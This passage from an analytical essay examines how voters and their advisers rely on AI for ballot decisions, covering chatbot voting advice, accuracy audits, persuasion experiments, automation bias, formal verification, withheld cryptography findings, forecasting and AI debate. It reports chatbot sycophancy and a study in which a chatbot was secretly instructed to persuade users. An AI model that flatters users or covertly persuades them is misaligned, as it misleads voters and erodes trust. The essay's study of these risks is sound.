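congruence = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is the party's position and wᵢ is the importance of the issue to the voter. The party positions came from a survey of political experts. Perfect agreement gives a score of zero. If a voter is at 8 on immigration and a party is at 10, the party loses 10 points if she rates the issue 5 for importance, but only 2 points if she rates it 1.

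Following Gemini's advice would have led just over half of the respondents to a party that matched their views better, and about 12 percent to one that matched them worse. For the rest, Gemini recommended the party they had voted for. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to the party on an issue of the highest importance. The predicted gain was 43 percent larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 percent larger for the least educated than for the most educated.

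Many voters also care about pensions, defence or who would become chancellor, so a method that considers only three issues will do better than they did on those three. As Atkinson and Saproza acknowledge, these gains therefore don't show that half of German voters chose the wrong party. It is also unclear whether Gemini saw how people had voted. Atkinson and Saproza say the model received only preferences and priorities, but their description of the uploaded files includes the party each person voted for.

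On the harder test, Gemini picked the most congruent of the seven parties for 68 percent of respondents, so nearly a third got worse advice than a simple formula would have given them. When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the exercise, 15 percent of respondents got a different recommendation, and a voter who asked only once wouldn't know whether hers might change too.

Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of respondents. The formula recommended the party to 19 percent, and 15 percent had voted for it. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to only 2 percent, compared with the formula's 5 percent. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the centre-right CDU/CSU or the pro-business FDP, so these recommendations usually got the side of politics right but not the party. The second run produced almost the same totals for each party, so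 chance doesn't explain the excess.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data, or that Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts, but they can't tell which. This uncertainty is a serious drawback compared with voting advice applications, whose developers usually publish their methods. The errors also favour the same party each time, so they don't cancel out. Other companies' models may or may not share this bias.

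Chatbots could still be useful if they reached people who never visit voting advice sites. Those sites' users are mostly young, educated and interested in politics. Atkinson and Saproza expect chatbots to reach people outside this group because so many people already use them for other things. The May poll gives some reason for doubt, since only 9 percent of voters who were undecided about Congress expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 15 percent of Democratic voters and 17 percent of Republican ones.

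Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, and in real conversations voters often reveal which way they are leaning. The German test was designed to avoid this problem. Adam Johnson, a West Virginian who spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT, called it a "people pleaser" in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). If a chatbot would endorse whichever candidate he already preferred, he learns nothing from its endorsement, though it may still make him more confident.

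### Accuracy

Chatbots became much more accurate on basic election questions within a few months. Researchers at States United, an American nonprofit, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI search about registration, voting by mail, candidates and similar topics for *AI and Elections* (2026). In autumn 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no factual errors in 402 answers.

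But many of the answers were incomplete. ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 89 percent of its answers about who was running for governor, and only 39 percent of its answers mentioned the state's official election website. On the day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still getting voting facts wrong.

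These audits provide little evidence about whether a chatbot can explain a ballot measure. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) covers 2,400 answers from six companies' models, but most of its prompts were about when, where and how to vote, and the rest were about past controversies. An auditor can check a registration deadline against an official website, but a claim about what Proposition 41 would do to the billionaire tax is much harder to check, because the effect depended on how courts would read both measures.

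Campaigns can also influence the material that chatbots find. Some strategists now publish more online in formats that chatbots tend to use, such as bullet points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The political scientist Yamil Velez told the paper that current tools probably benefit candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. A chatbot could therefore give a lopsided picture even if all its facts are correct.

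### Changing voters' minds

In 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published four experiments in which people talked to a chatbot that argued for one side of an election. One was about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. In the US presidential experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that this is roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements, and that the effects were larger in Canada and Poland. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

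Chatbots can also get people to act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who already did. This suggests that chatbots might be as useful to a ballot campaign for getting supporters to vote as for winning over opponents.

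A chatbot can change people's opinions without being told to persuade them. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with AI models that acted as ordinary discussion partners. Their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as those of people who had discussed the same proposals in deliberative polls, where a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in small groups. Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the chatbots didn't bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. One possible reason is that people in a private chat don't have to listen to anyone from the other party.

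In all of these studies, researchers paid people to have a political conversation, which most chatbot users rarely do. Velez and colleagues therefore built a general-purpose chatbot and studied 3,160 registered voters who used it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks in 2026, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. Another group used a normal version for those eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

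The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. If support for a $1,500 monthly payment is treated as a vote on a ballot measure, the hidden persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The true effect of the hidden persuasion could be anywhere from a small loss to a gain of almost 4 points.

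Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. The mentions were also brief, and users who were likely to see more of them didn't change their minds more. Some people still noticed, and the group rated the chatbot as more biased than other users did and was less willing to keep using it.

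This is good evidence that a company couldn't easily change many votes by slipping politics into conversations about recipes. It is much less reassuring about voters who ask a chatbot how to vote on Proposition 40, because they start the political conversation themselves. If 8 percent of voters had asked chatbots that all argued for the tax, and each conversation had a 21-point effect, the yes vote would have risen by about 1.7 points. That is less than the 2.9 points Proposition 40 needed, but it would be enough to decide a closer vote. The 1.7-point estimate is probably too high, since the experiment measured opinions immediately after the conversation and mostly among people who had disagreed with the chatbot.

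Voters can resist a chatbot they distrust, even when it is correcting a false belief. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. ChatGPT was less persuasive when a short message had told them that it was biased against their side. A party that wanted its supporters to ignore accurate information could therefore benefit from calling the chatbot biased.

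## Advisers who rely on AI analysis they cannot evaluate

A voter who never uses a chatbot may still be relying on AI analysis, because the group she trusts may have used it to decide what to recommend. Suppose a hospital workers' union is deciding whether to support a new initiative. An analyst on its staff uses an AI model to assess how the measure would affect hospital budgets. The model predicts that it would probably cut them, depending on how courts read one clause. The analyst can't follow the calculation, but it looks sensible, so she puts the conclusion in a memo. The union's board reads the memo and opposes the measure. The voter sees the union listed as an opponent on the ballot and votes no. Much the same can happen when a state senator asks an aide for a briefing before taking a position.

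The advice reaches the voter without the model's "probably". That could happen without AI too, but an analyst who had done the work herself could defend the conclusion. The union's analyst can only ask the model to defend it, and she can't tell whether the defence is good. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that people mistake the step-by-step reasoning models display for understanding, although that reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. The paper offers no new data, but if it is right, asking for an explanation could make the analyst more confident without making her better at spotting mistakes.

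### How reliable the chain is

Let a be the probability that the AI correctly identifies which option is better for the voter. The adviser catches a share d of its wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share e of its right ones. On a yes-or-no question, rejecting a wrong answer leaves him with the right one, so the probability that he ends up with the right answer is

q = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)d.

The first term covers right answers that he keeps, and the second covers wrong answers that he corrects.

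As before, c is the probability that the adviser shares the voter's interests. If he doesn't, following him gives her the right vote only when he is mistaken. She is therefore right with probability cq + (1 − c)(1 − q), which simplifies to

1/2 + (2c − 1)(q − 1/2).

This is the earlier formula for following an adviser, with k equal to 2q − 1. The table assumes that c is 0.9.

| AI accuracy (a) | Errors caught (d) | Right answers rejected (e) | Adviser right (q) | Voter right |
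|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 82% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 66% |
| 0.70 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.85 | 78% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 86% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 80% |

An adviser who catches half of a mediocre AI's errors helps the voter a great deal. But if the AI is very good and he also rejects a tenth of its right answers, he makes things worse, because the AI gives nineteen right answers for every wrong one. In the last row, 79 percent of his rejections are mistakes.

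In general, checking helps only if d/e is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, the adviser must catch its errors at more than about 2.3 times the rate at which he rejects its right answers. That threshold rises to 19 times if the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and to 99 times if it is right 99 percent of the time.

So an adviser can be a good guide without understanding the analysis, provided its source is reliable. That should reassure people who defend voting by cues, but it also means that voters can no longer judge an adviser's reliability from his credentials, which are some evidence of d and e but little evidence of a. Suppose a group of economists uses an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, catches half its errors and rejects 5 percent of its right answers, while a group of volunteers simply repeats the recommendations of an AI that is right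 95 percent of the time. A voter who follows the economists will be right 75 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for one who follows the volunteers. Economists may be better at choosing an AI, but the voter can't see which one they chose.

Advisers may not know how accurate the AI analysis is either. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a commercial model for detecting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers did, they found that it missed two thirds of cases. Doctors see one patient at a time, so they had no way of noticing how often it missed cases overall. A union that takes positions on a few measures every two years has far fewer cases to learn from, and it may never find out what most of those measures did.

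### Whether experts catch AI errors

Experts seem to do best when they can check an AI's answer directly against its source. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check whether debt collectors' claims met the legal requirements for winning a case that the debtor hadn't contested. Half had an AI assistant that linked each conclusion to a highlighted passage in the case file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others, took a quarter less time and caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

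The study also gives figures for the AI alone, so we can compare q with a. On whether the file proved the debtor's address, the AI was right 89 percent of the time and students using it 92 percent. On whether the collector had asked for more than the original complaint allowed, the AI was right 93 percent of the time and students using it 91 percent. These gaps are small and could be due to chance, but the second is what we would see if the students' review made the AI's answers less accurate.

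A revenue forecast has no highlighted passage to check it against. Some of the diagnostic experiments that Sánchez reviews come closer to this situation, because the doctors had to exercise judgement. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The most experienced rated 82 percent correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 percent to 20 percent. At those rates, even the most experienced group would be more accurate than the AI only if the AI was right less than about 72 percent of the time, and would be less accurate than a better AI. However, the experiment was unusually hard on the radiologists, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

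Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who could consult unaltered ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 percent on six cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 percent. The drop was presumably about twice as large on the three cases with errors, since the advice on the other three was unaltered. The trial had no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse.

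Military cadets were harder to mislead. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point and 702 young members of the public to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then showed them advice. When an AI gave wrong advice that people could check against a guide, cadets switched to it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the public 18 percent. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 percent of all trials, which would imply a very high e. But they count 516 such trials among cadets, about as many as there were easy trials with any AI advice, so the count probably includes many trials where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject.

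Extra work also made people less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion in an experiment with 2,784 participants, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). An analyst with fourteen measures to cover has the same reason to skip checking the AI's work as Downs's voter has to skip the guide, though her job gives her a stronger motive to get it right.

That motive may matter a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, with four that didn't. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Only three of the nine that found bias did so, and the bias in those three was much weaker. A tax economist reviewing a tax measure may therefore catch considerably more errors than the experiments suggest.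 A small advocacy group's only policy analyst, who covers taxes one week and prisons the next, is probably more like the experimental subjects.

Experts could also lose the ability to check AI analysis. Sánchez found only one direct study of this, from four Polish clinics where 19 experienced doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth 28.4 percent of the time in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4 percent of the time in the three months after. Differences between patients could explain the drop, and three months is too short to show a lasting loss. If an analyst's d fell from 0.5 to 0.25 while her AI's accuracy stayed at 70 percent, the voter's chance of being right would fall from 78 to 72 percent. If the AI's accuracy rose to 90 percent over the same period, the voter would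 still be more likely to be right than before.

### When the AI is right and the expert is wrong

Trusting AI advice too little does more harm as the AI improves, but most warnings are about experts who trust it too much. In another trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. Those with access scored 76 percent and the others 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The researchers didn't measure why, but the doctors may have asked GPT-4 the wrong questions or dismissed good answers that contradicted their first impression.

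Physicists have made this mistake with much stronger models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations, collected from experts who had already solved them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Its score looked lower at first because several more of its answers differed from the experts' own. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in those original solutions, and in each case the corrected solution agreed with the AI. If these specialists had trusted their own answers, they would have rejected several correct ones on problems they had supplied themselves.

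In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they audited older tests. On three sets of problems from public sources, 148 of the 152 supposed AI errors they examined were faults in the test or the grading. Much of this was software failing to recognise the same formula in a different form, which reveals little about human reviewers. But on a condensed matter physics test written by experts, 29 of the 50 questions needed repair.

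With web access, the other four agents that Chandra and colleagues tested got between 21 and 46 of the problems right. So two advisers could both truthfully say they had used AI, even if one had relied on a system less than half as accurate as the other's.

In one trial of a risk-assessment tool, described in *Man and machine* (2026), judges making real decisions followed its recommendations 70 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't show whether they were right to reject the rest. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, estimated how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm's recommendations on bail. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm, so a rule against overriding it would have prevented some good decisions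 as well as many bad ones.

An AI that gets 98 percent of physics calculations right may not do as well on ballot measures, whose effects are much harder to confirm. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models systematically failed on policy questions where the research findings were counter-intuitive. Newer models may do better, but an adviser's intuition is likely to agree with the model's wrong answer on these questions, so d could be lowest where the AI most needs checking.

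### AI in policy work

Legislators and ballot campaigns rarely explain how they produce their analysis, so it is hard to know how many already depend on AI. There is more evidence about government departments. A 2024 survey cited in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) found that public-sector professionals in Britain were already using generative AI widely, with little guidance. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists policymaking tasks that language models can do, such as searching parliamentary debates, comparing large sets of documents and writing a first draft, and suggests that they are currently best at drafting. A legislator's aide could use them for all of these. Drafting may be the riskiest use for an adviser who can't evaluate the content, because a memo can read well even when its argument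 is weak.

*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) tested AI on part of this work by comparing its analysis of public opinion with reports by human analysts. The AI found many of the same main themes and worked faster, but the reliability of its summaries remained a concern. Summarising what people think about a policy is also easier than predicting what the policy would do.

Some failures have become public because the reports cited research that doesn't exist. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for a Canadian province about its shortage of nurses and doctors. The consultancy's report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers. KPMG, another large consultancy, published a paper on the benefits of AI that was full of AI fabrications, according to *A report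 on the benefits of AI* (Moon, 2026). KPMG withdrew the paper after an AI-detection firm examined its citations, according to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026).

Governments have had the same trouble. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (Crosscheck, 2026) reports that a federal judge in the United States found the health department had based its teen pregnancy policy on citations that don't exist. Nonexistent citations are a common sign of AI use, but they don't prove it.

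Anyone can catch an invented reference by looking it up, even without knowing anything about health policy, but apparently nobody did so before publication in these cases. This suggests that d can be very low even for the errors that are easiest to catch. The cases can't show how common such failures are, because reports corrected before publication don't make the news. A false reference shows that the authors hadn't read the study they were relying on, which a voter who trusted them for their research would want to know, even though it doesn't make their conclusion wrong.

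### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

Philosophers disagree about whether someone in the union analyst's position should use her own judgement at all. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes a view called AI preemptionism, which holds that when an AI system is reliably better than you at some kind of question, its answer should replace your own reasons for belief. The argument is that if the AI is right more often than you are, mixing your judgement with its answer risks making you less accurate. In the chain formula, this means setting d and e to zero and accepting q = a.

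Lange objects that even a very accurate AI may lack information that the user has, and that a user impressed by its record may wrongly assume it has already accounted for that information. People could also keep relying on a bad AI because it doesn't show the hesitation or inconsistency that can expose a bad human expert. And a doctor who discards her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output has nothing left to reason from. This last objection applies better to a system that labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which will give reasons when asked, though they may not be the real ones.

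Lange would instead have users treat the AI's answer as a strong reason to weigh with their own. They should defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has relevant information that the AI probably didn't consider.

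This view is closer to preemptionism than it sounds, since on both views the analyst will usually do what the AI recommends. The exceptions don't include a vague feeling that the answer is wrong, but they are still useful to her because she can apply them without redoing the calculation. For example, if she knows that a hospital contract expires next year and the AI's analysis omits it, she can add that fact and ask again.

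The bail study offers some support for this distinction. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that judges who improved on the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information it didn't have, while the others were more likely to overreact to striking events. Advisers might therefore keep most of the benefit of checking and avoid much of the harm if they override an AI only when they can name something it missed.

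Lange also expects that weighing the AI's answer will keep experts' skills from fading, because they have to stay involved. That seems likely only if they form their own view before reading the AI's. An analyst who reads the answer first and then looks for objections may get little practice at the analysis itself. Chandra and colleagues note that some of the problems in their paper would until recently have made good first projects for new researchers. Similarly, if AI summarises every initiative, junior policy analysts may never learn to write summaries well enough to check the AI's.

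According to Lange, few current systems deserve this kind of deference. They would need a sustained record of accuracy in the relevant area, continuing checks on their reliability and a way for users to notice failures. AI has improved a great deal since Lange wrote, but greater accuracy meets only the first of these requirements.

### Whose interests the framing serves

An AI can get every fact right and still lead the union to the wrong position by the way it frames the question. An analysis of a billionaire tax could emphasise the revenue in the first year or the risk that rich people leave over the next twenty years. It could compare the tax with having no new money for hospitals, or with raising the same money in some other way. An expert would notice these choices and might disagree with them, but an adviser who can't evaluate the analysis may not realise they are choices.

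Sánchez describes an audit of a health care algorithm that shows how much such a choice can matter. The commercial system selected American patients for extra care, using their past medical costs as a measure of how ill they were. Since less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the system overlooked many Black patients who needed help. In a simulation that measured illness directly, Black patients' share of those selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The system was accurate at the task its developers had set, but the doctors using it had no way to see that the task was wrong.

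In the chain formula, an answer counts as right only if it is right for the voter, so a framing that works against her lowers a. Suppose a model's analysis is correct 95 percent of the time, but on a fifth of measures it applies a standard that favours the option worse for her. Then a is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.77. With c still at 0.9 and no checking, her chance of voting correctly falls from 86 to 72 percent, even though the union is as friendly to her as before.

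The framing could favour several parties. One is the AI's developer, which would have a stake in a measure to regulate AI or raise electricity prices for data centres. Another is whoever wrote most of the material the model draws on, and campaigns already try to influence that material. The framing could also favour the union's existing opinion, because chatbots tend to agree with their users and the analyst's question may reveal which answer her board wants. The companies that build AI systems and the people who use them face the social and economic pressures that create conflicts of interest for human experts, even though, as Lange notes, the systems themselves do not.

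A voter can often use a union's history and membership to judge whether it is on her side. She has no comparable information about an AI system that the union used but the ballot doesn't name. Even if she knew which system it was, she would also need to know what the analyst had asked it.

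## Checks that can replace an adviser's own understanding

The union's analyst can't follow the model's calculation, but that matters less if something else would catch its mistakes. She needs a check that rejects many of the AI's wrong answers (a high d in the chain formula) and few of its right ones (a low e), and somebody else can carry it out.

*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) sets out three conditions, besides accuracy, that an AI system must meet before a professional is justified in relying on one of its answers. The system must make the limits of its competence clear, even when the user pushes back. It must let the user trace its claims to evidence and challenge them. It must also give proper weight to what users and affected people already know, so a model that dismissed nurses' accounts of how their wards work would fail. Karnatak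 and colleagues hold that meeting one condition cannot make up for failing another.

An analyst would want all these conditions met, but they seem too strict as a test of when she may rely on an answer. Even if a system explains itself badly, she could reasonably trust a calculation that a separate program has checked. The conditions also concern people who use the system. The voter never sees its output, so he needs checks that work for people who don't use it.

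### Machine-checked proofs

Formal verification is the strictest such check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is written as code. The computer accepts it only if every step follows from the ones before, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Lean checks only the statement that somebody typed in. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. A natural-looking translation into Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, and since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the translated statement is false and nobody could prove it. A mistranslation that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because it could pass the check without settling the original question.

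In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

Checking the statement can take an expert a few seconds or a very long time. The formal statement of one theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Running the check can also require a powerful computer. Xena describes a check of Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory and could be finished only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

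Some results need no proof because anyone can try them. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, compares two attacks that an Anthropic model found in July. One recovered keys from a weakened version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, in a few hours, so a sceptic could run the code. The other, on a reduced version of the AES cipher, would take 2⁸⁹ operations, which is too many for anyone to run, so experts have to study the argument.

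Very few policy questions are as exact as a theorem. The union behind California's billionaire tax projected about $100 billion in revenue, which is 5 percent of $2 trillion. A computer can check the multiplication, and with more work it could check a whole budget model for algebra mistakes, but it can't check whether the billionaires would still have $2 trillion that the state could tax when the payment was due.

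### Published and withheld cryptography findings

Two sets of AI discoveries in late 2026 show how much outsiders depend on what experts are allowed to see. Suppose a state asks its voters to approve a bond to replace the encryption on all its computers within a year. Hardly any of them can judge the mathematics, so they have to rely on what experts say.

The first set concerned lattices, the mathematical structures behind new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic shared its results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later, with Lean proofs. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day, found that the new quantum attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the weakest versions of the standards, many more than the best known attacks need.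 The panel expected others to improve the attack, but recommended continuing the move to the new standards.

Others could then examine the results themselves. A day later, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, in which Ryan (2026) also concluded that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography. NIST (2026), the agency responsible for the American standards, assessed the results and said it remained confident in those standards. But when Anthropic published, only AI models had compared the formal statements with the papers, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. The panel had also used AI models to help estimate the computing resources the attack would need.

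The second set concerned encryption already in use. On 2 December, three American agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting it, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on the same day the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say when the discoveries were made.

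Experts had to guess, and Soghoian (2026) collects some of their attempts in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The head of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised assuming that both main kinds of current web encryption were affected. The maintainer of a respected cryptography library inferred from the NSA's guidance that the attack might work against one of them using ordinary computers. A former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) reported in *The world is not ending* that even cybersecurity experts had struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

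A citizen therefore had much less evidence in the second case, even though both companies and several agencies agreed. If the two rivals found the weaknesses separately, that is strong evidence, but she had only their word that they did. Britain's cybersecurity agency called the discovery new and valid. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The agencies' agreement adds much less if the British relied on the American assessment than if they tested the discovery themselves.

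Any cryptographer could look for a mistake in the lattice papers, and finding one would have made headlines, so the lack of a serious objection was informative. The lack of objections to the withheld findings was less informative, because only a small group had seen them.

The companies' own behaviour is some evidence for their claim that the weaknesses are real. Both moved the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they probably wouldn't have done if they didn't believe the claim. Their behaviour is weaker evidence for their claim that the public faces no immediate threat, because they would have done the same if the danger had been worse than they admitted.

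For the voter with the bond measure, the advice was consistent on the direction but not on the speed. Britain kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the most important systems, while Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to finish three years earlier. The right date depends partly on what the weaknesses are, which she can't find out.

Secrecy may still have been the right choice, since publishing an attack helps attackers. Soghoian proposes briefing independent cryptographers and letting them talk. A similar approach worked for the lattice results, which the panel saw before the public did. A panel could tell voters "we have seen it, and a year is soon enough" without revealing the attack. That would give voters much of what they need, provided the panel's members were free to disagree in public.

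### Track records

An adviser who can't follow an AI's reasoning can still ask how often it has been right. With forecasts this takes some care, because "70 percent likely" is neither right nor wrong if the event happens. The forecasting platform Metaculus bases its scores on logarithms, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*. On a yes-or-no question, the comparison between two forecasters is essentially

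100 × ln(p / q),

where p is the probability that the first gave to what actually happened, and q is the probability that the second gave to it. Suppose the first says that an event is 80 percent likely and the second says 60 percent. If it happens, the first forecaster gains 29 points. If it doesn't, he loses 69, because he gave that outcome only 20 percent and his rival gave it 40.

This rule rewards honesty. With a score of 100 × ln(p), someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely expects to score −61 if she says so and −76 if she exaggerates to 90 percent. She can't improve her expected score by sounding surer than she is, whereas most people who give political advice can gain by doing so.

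Metaculus regularly compares ten professional forecasters with a team of AI bots. Wilson and Bash explain that it hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals won by 20 points per question, roughly what they would gain by putting 61 percent on the right answer whenever the bots put 50. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports a lead of only 1.25 points for spring 2026, and the margin of error included a small win for the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of 0.26 points, which is statistically a tie.

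*Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) also reports that, on a different benchmark, AI had probably reached parity with skilled forecasters by July. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had argued a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

A good AI forecaster now has a record that few human advisers could match, but only particular systems have such a record. The summer tie was between the professionals and the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

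The forecasting record also comes from questions that resolve within months, such as how many cars a company will deliver in a quarter. As with the carbon tax, a ballot measure's most important effects may take many years to appear and be hard to measure even then. If the measure fails, forecasts of its effects can't be scored at all. Californians rejected the billionaire tax, so nobody will know whether $100 billion was a good forecast. A system could be excellent at predicting events and still be poor at predicting the effects of a policy that no state has tried.

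Voters also see too few measures to build up a record of an adviser's accuracy themselves. Even if they could learn the right answer to all fourteen measures on a ballot, an adviser who tossed coins would get at least ten right about 9 percent of the time. With twenty such advisers, there is about an 85 percent chance that at least one would do that well, and that adviser would presumably advertise the result.

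Advisers could make their forecasts easier to score by breaking them up. A union that expects a tax to raise $100 billion could also forecast how much it would raise in the first year, and how many taxpayers would leave before then, if the measure passed. Over many measures in many states, such forecasts would give advisers a track record on roughly the right kind of question. That record would still be of little help in judging their forecasts for the twentieth year.

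### Debate in front of a less expert judge

Another option is to have two AI systems argue opposite sides and let the analyst decide who won. She may recognize a bad argument once an opponent points it out, even if she would have missed it alone. The students in Boudreau and McCubbins's study gained little from two rival experts, but those experts could only name an answer, not argue for it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps judges answer questions about a story they haven't read. Two AI models read the story and argued for different answers, and the judges could see which of the models' quotations really came from it. Human judges picked the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 percent.

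Judges also seem to do better when they hear two experts argue opposite sides than when they hear one who may be dishonest. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate similar questions. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after hearing a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

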